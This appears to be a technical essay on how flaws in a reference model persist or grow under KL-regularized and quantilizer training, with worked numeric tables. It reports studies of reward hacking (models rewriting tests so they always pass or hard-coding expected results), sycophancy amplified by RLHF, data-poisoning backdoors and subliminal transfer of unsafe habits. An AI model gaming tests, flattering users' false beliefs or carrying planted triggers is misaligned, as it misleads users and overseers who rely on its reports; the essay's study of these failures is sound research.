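An optimizer can keep all of its reference's flaws under any limit on distance, because copying the reference exactly leaves it at a distance of zero. A pessimistic reference guards against a learned model's mistakes about people, but not against flaws that the people themselves have or that come from the texts and models developers used to train the reference.

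### Persistence, amplification and absence

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(u(a)/β) and then rescales so that the total is 1. The rescaling cancels when we compare two responses a and b:

P\*(a)/P\*(b) = Q(a)/Q(b) × exp((u(a) − u(b))/β).

The reference's flaws can therefore affect the trained policy in three ways:

- Persistence: if a flawed response earns the same reward as a good one, their odds stay exactly as they were under the reference, whatever the value of β.
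- Amplification: if the flawed response earns more, its odds grow by a factor of exp(reward gap/β).
- Absence: if the reference never gives a good response, the trained policy never gives it either, however high its reward.

Suppose a reference model fails a programming task 70% of the time, solves it honestly 27% of the time and passes the tests by cheating 3% of the time. A failure scores 0 and an honest solution scores 1. The table shows what happens if cheating also scores 1, and if it scores 1.5.

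| Policy | Honest, if cheating scores 1 | Cheating | Honest, if cheating scores 1.5 | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 27% | 3% | 27% | 3% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 48% | 5% | 47% | 9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 68% | 8% | 60% | 18% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 6% | 94% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.3 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

When honest passes and cheats score equally, one passing answer in ten is a cheat at every β. But the overall rate of cheating rises from 3% to 10%, because training replaces failures with both honest passes and cheats. A bad answer can therefore become more common even when its odds relative to a good answer stay the same.

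When cheating scores half a point more, a weak KL penalty makes it the usual answer. The quantilizer can multiply the probability of cheating by at most 1/q, or about 3.3 here, however high cheating scores. At q = 0.1, the same limit would let cheating reach 30% of answers. Neither method can produce a solution the reference never writes, so an elegant one worth 3 points would still have a probability of zero in every row.

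In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same equation to work out which answers remain likely after training. In one of their small simulations, an answer that began 15 times as likely as an equally rewarded one was still 15 times as likely at the end. They also calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other if both started equally likely.

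### Biased references and minority views

A reward learned from people's preferences doesn't necessarily correct a biased reference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers the case β = 1, where the trained model's odds of giving one answer over another are the reference's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer that answer. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference gives A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time. The trained model's odds for A are then 4/99, so it gives A only about 4% of the time and B about 96% of the time.

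A weaker penalty overcomes this bias but introduces another, toward the majority's answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that training raises people's preference odds to the power 1/β. If the reference is neutral between A and B, an 80 to 20 preference at β = 0.1 becomes 4¹⁰ to 1, and the model gives the minority's answer about one time in a million. With the biased reference, a β of about 0.23 would give exactly 80% and 20%, but a question where the reference had a different bias would need a different β.

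Slocum and colleagues therefore split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One rewards variety (the entropy of the policy, weighted by α), and the other penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference (weighted by β). The best policy is then proportional to

Q(a)^(β/α) exp(u(a)/α).

| Training method | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 1% |
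| KL penalty, β = 1 | 4% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.99% |
| Separate weights, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 72% |

The experiments used Mistral 7B, an open language model. When asked for short stories about a doctor, a model trained in the standard way often reused the same name and family relationship. The new method made the stories more varied and reduced their quality much less than sampling more randomly, the usual remedy. It worked best with α set between the standard value and the one that represents all views in proportion. Exaggerating the majority view can also be useful, because raters disagreed on about 37% of comparisons in the data and much of that disagreement may have been random error.

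Splitting the penalty brings back rare opinions by making everything rare more common, so it also weakens the protection against rare harms. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a response that is a million times as likely as another under the reference becomes only about four times as likely, before rewards are taken into account. Even at α = 2β, a setting the researchers used for the stories, a million to one becomes a thousand to one.

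### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training makes it worse. When a prompt contains a mistake, the reference's responses either agree with it or correct it. If m₁ is the average of exp(u/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over the corrections, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

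When the penalty is strong, this ratio depends mainly on which group has the higher average reward. When the penalty is weak, a few responses with very high rewards can determine the ratio. Suppose the reference agrees with the user 20% of the time. Every correction scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5%, perhaps the most flattering ones, score 5. Corrections score higher on average, and at β = 5 training lowers agreement to 18%. But agreement rises to 43% at β = 1 and to 97% at β = 0.5. A developer who tested only β = 5 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

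A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would agree 10% of the time in this example, because the flattering responses make up 1% of the reference and the quantilizer can multiply their probability by at most ten.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-N to an ordinary chat model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell with N on the others. A version of the chat model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before that training.

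The best-of-N test supports the proposed mechanism, because the measured reward gap predicted the direction of change. The 30% to 40% figure is a less certain estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the model to agree or disagree instead of waiting for it to do so on its own.

The reward gap comes from the people who compare responses, who may prefer supportive answers or share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this. They propose subtracting

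β ln(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of every agreeing response whenever this amount is positive. In the example at β = 1, the deduction is about 1.1 points, and the rate of agreement returns from 43% to 20%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference, this one is closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

The correction keeps sycophancy from growing but leaves the model exactly as sycophantic as its reference, so a developer who wants less sycophancy has to deduct more or start from a better reference. The correction also requires an automatic detector of agreement, and a model under strong optimization may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

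### Good answers that the reference lacks

A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so an answer that seems absent from the reference is usually just extremely rare. Weakening the penalty enough to bring out such an answer will first bring out any hack that scores as well and is less rare. Suppose the reference gives an ordinary answer half the time and an excellent one once in a trillion times, and the excellent one scores one point more. The two become equally likely when the penalty weight β is 1/ln(5 × 10¹¹), or about 0.037. But a hack that scores as well as the excellent answer and occurs once in a million times under the reference would then be a million times as common as either of them.

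Training might never reach even this result, because the model learns from responses it actually writes. Ten million samples from the reference would have about a one in 100,000 chance of including the excellent answer.

The direction of the KL penalty matters too. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under a forward KL penalty, the best policy can give some probability to high-scoring responses that the reference never produces. A response's absence from the reference therefore no longer rules it out, even if the response is harmful.

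They also propose a way to promote rare good answers while keeping the usual penalty. The method sets a threshold for a good score and adjusts the rewards above it so that all responses that pass become equally likely. In their tests, this improved quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. But a cheat that passes the threshold gets the same promotion. If the programming example had one honest solution and one cheat, the method would change their odds from 9:1 to 1:1.

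### Hacking habits from fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a small model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning begins. Any cheating in those answers then becomes part of the starting model, which usually also serves as the reference.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, traced this process in an arithmetic game. In one problem, the model must combine 6, 83, 96 and 10 into an expression equal to 57, using each number once. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the researchers withheld from training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem.

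They collected about 16,000 worked answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test so that it would always pass. The researchers kept every answer that passed the test, which is common practice, but filtering on a proxy reward like this removes honest failures and keeps successful cheating. Of the 15,599 answers left, about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

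Eight open models then went through reinforcement learning. Without the fine-tuning, only two learned to cheat. After the fine-tuning, several others did too, although they almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began exploiting the test within 100 training steps and ended up cheating on more than 96% of problems. Their true reward fell as cheating replaced honest solutions they had been able to find. Llama 3.1 8B received the same fine-tuning but hardly ever cheated, so contaminated data doesn't always have this effect.

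The fine-tuning data also influenced how the models cheated. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it almost always overrode the test, as o4-mini had done. A smaller model that learned to cheat without fine-tuning instead changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, cheats rose from 3% to 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing answers. The model often cheated by writing the expected test results directly into its program.

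This is far more cheating than persistence alone would produce. Suppose a model cheats 1.2% of the time and its honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. If passing answers kept the same relative odds as in the reference, about 4% of them would be cheats. On problems the model almost never solves honestly, nearly all passing answers would be cheats, but this can't explain why models abandoned solutions they could find. Khalifa and colleagues don't list a KL penalty among their training settings, so the experiment doesn't show how well a strong anchor would have limited the cheating.

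Li and colleagues suggest an explanation based on their finding that wrong answers spread when many problems accept them. Rewriting the test works on every problem in Countdown-Code, so each success reinforces the same behaviour. They contrast this with Zhang's 2026 comparison of strict and faulty test suites, in which the faults differed from task to task and the wrong programs a trained model wrote seemed to be ones its base model already wrote. On Li and colleagues' account, training tends to make a hack more common if it works on nearly every problem and less common if it works on very few. Zhang's case, in which hacks merely persisted, may lie in between, but Li and colleagues haven't tested this on large models.

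### Poisoned training data

Someone can also put a flaw into the reference on purpose. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds training texts that teach the model to misbehave, often only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called a trigger.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) examined whether such flaws survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In four separate attacks, an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data tried to make the model reveal confidential text from its prompt, favour certain beliefs, refuse to give useful answers, or comply with harmful requests. The first three effects survived the later training, but compliance with harmful requests did not. The refusals could survive even when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the data.

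This pattern fits the formula for the odds. Safety training directly rewards refusing harmful requests, so complying earns a lower reward than refusing. The training probably contains few comparisons that would penalize a false belief about a product, so the belief persists.

Two later experiments also show that training can remove a backdoor (a behaviour that a trigger sets off). *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90 texts, was enough to make a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Poisoned models then served as the references for Direct Preference Optimization, and training on clean preferences switched the backdoor off, even though the method anchors the new model to the poisoned one. A large enough reward gap can easily suppress a backdoor in this way. If the reference gives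 the unwanted response 90% of the time and that response scores one point less than a refusal, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives it about 0.04% of the time.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), further fine-tuning on good behaviour reduced the success of a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model to almost zero. This is encouraging for harms that developers know to train against, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning would remove flaws nobody has thought to penalize.

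The same paper finds that the number of poisoned texts an attacker needs hardly depends on the amount of clean data. If so, adding more clean data wouldn't dilute a flaw. Khalifa and colleagues argue that in their smaller models the proportion of cheating examples mattered instead. They trained models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and higher proportions led to earlier cheating. But because every set was the same size, the number of cheats also rose, from 100 to 400, so we can't tell whether the number or the proportion was responsible.

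### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who reads every training example may still miss a flaw. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, then collect its answers to questions on other topics and fine-tune a student on them. They then ask the student about animals. The trait transfers most reliably when teacher and student come from the same original model, but it can sometimes pass between different models if the questions cover many subjects.

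The trait seems to pass through small patterns in the data that depend on the model's internal weights, not through the data's meaning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma models and 1.3 in Llama models.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) extends the concern to unsafe habits in agents that use tools. The researchers filtered out visible signs of the habits, which removed between 39% and 84% of the teachers' outputs depending on the habit. Students trained on the remaining outputs still acquired the habits. These outputs looked slightly more cautious than ordinary ones, so a student that copied only the visible choices would have become safer. But they also differed in style. The biased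 teachers' plans were about 9 to 14 words long, while the original model's were about 65, and a simple classifier that counted words could tell the two sets apart perfectly. With larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters), the filter removed much less, and the students still acquired the habits.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect also depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In tests with Qwen models, the trait weakened or disappeared when the system prompt during testing differed from the one during fine-tuning. This makes some of the original demonstrations less alarming, but it does little to protect a deployed model, which may well run with the same system prompt its developers used in training.

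A KL penalty can't remove a trait that the reference already has, because dropping the trait uses some of the optimizer's divergence budget and copying it uses none. Earlier researchers used a penalty towards the original model against subliminal learning, and it works only because that model doesn't yet have the trait.

### Repairing the reference

Removing bad examples before fine-tuning worked well in Countdown-Code. Khalifa and colleagues deleted all the cheating answers from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. Stricter prompt instructions also reduced cheating, but the strictest version cut honest solutions to zero. Reducing the reward when the model cheated worked better than instructions and let honest performance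 keep improving.

The filter could be perfect because a program can check whether an arithmetic expression equals 57. In most tasks, some bad examples would get past the filter, and how much this matters depends on the optimizer. Suppose cheats make up 1.2% of the reference's responses and score one point more than honest answers.

| Cheats the filter catches | Left in the reference | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
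|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 12% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.12% | 1.2% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 0.0012% | 0.012% | 21% |

Cutting the rate of cheating in the reference tenfold also cuts the quantilizer's rate tenfold. Under a weak KL penalty, a filter that catches 90% of cheats in the reference has almost no effect on how often the resulting system cheats. To keep that system's cheating at 1%, the developer would have to reduce cheating in the reference to about one response in 2.2 million.

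Filters are even weaker against deliberate or hidden flaws. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier work in which no tested filter reliably removed a bias hidden in a dataset, even when the defenders knew what to look for. The paper's own method compares suspect answers with clean ones and looks for a consistent shift in meaning towards some topic. It scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when the researchers knew which model had produced the data and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use the method to decide which datasets to distrust, but not to find the individual examples to delete.

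Besides removing bad examples, developers can add good ones. Dhoot and colleagues tried this when they used character training to make models more risk-averse. The results were uneven and the training had unintended effects, so a reference repaired this way still needs testing for new flaws.

Another option is to change the reference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference training, describes methods that average several reference models and methods that use none. If one of three models shows a flaw 3% of the time and the others never do, a simple average of their probabilities shows it 1% of the time. Averaging also helps when some of the models lack a good answer, since only one of them needs to have it. But it doesn't remove a flaw that all three share, which is likely if they learned from similar data or the same teacher. Using no reference removes the penalty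 that would pass on its flaws, but the starting model still has those flaws, and the penalty's limit on new harms is lost.

In a case like Countdown-Code, a developer could also compute the penalty against the model from before the contaminated fine-tuning. Cheating would then use up some of the budget, but so would every useful skill the fine-tuning taught.

### How strong the anchor should be

A strong anchor preserves the reference's flaws, while a weak one offers little protection, so the best strength depends on whether optimizing the proxy would reduce or worsen those flaws. Suppose the reference gives wrong answers 40% of the time, and an automatic verifier makes random errors. In the first case, the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. In the second, it accepts 30% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. The table shows how often the optimal policy under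 a KL penalty gives a wrong answer in each case.

| β | Verifier favours correct answers | Verifier favours wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 41% |
| 1 | 27% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The strong anchor keeps errors that training with a good verifier would have removed, but it prevents a collapse when the verifier is bad. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of the training process. Without a penalty, wrong answers either disappear or take over completely, depending on the verifier. Any KL penalty makes training settle somewhere in between, but with a very small β this point can be arbitrarily close to total failure.

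Li and colleagues conclude that anchoring helps only if the reference's mix of honest and hacked answers is better than the mix that training would otherwise reach. Moya and colleagues show how anchoring can do harm. Suppose a model has improved until 90% of its accepted answers are correct, compared with only 60% of the reference's. If the verifier accepts every answer, a penalty that restores the reference's proportions pulls the model back towards 60%.

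*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that the quality of the reference can differ between tasks even for one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table compares a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.3) with a method that keeps retraining the model on correct solutions it found earlier. Success means solving a problem in at least one of eight attempts.

| Task | Method | Variety of solutions | Success |
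|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Retraining on earlier solutions | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Retraining on earlier solutions | 0.039 | 81.6% |

In PantryPlan, the reference already produced varied solutions, with a score of 0.91, and the penalty preserved that variety without reducing success. In MathIR, the same penalty kept the model from learning to solve most of the problems.

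The anchor does little to prevent the removal of a rare flaw. Removing a behaviour that the reference shows with probability ε requires a divergence of −ln(1 − ε) nats from the reference, which is about 0.01 nats for a flaw that occurs 1% of the time and 0.69 nats for one that occurs half the time. At β = 0.1, removing the rarer flaw would incur a penalty of about 0.001 reward points. Rare flaws persist mainly because the proxy reward does not penalise them.

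Developers could compare the two mixes by auditing answers from the reference and from the trained model. This would show whether a common flaw had grown, but it would probably miss a rare one.
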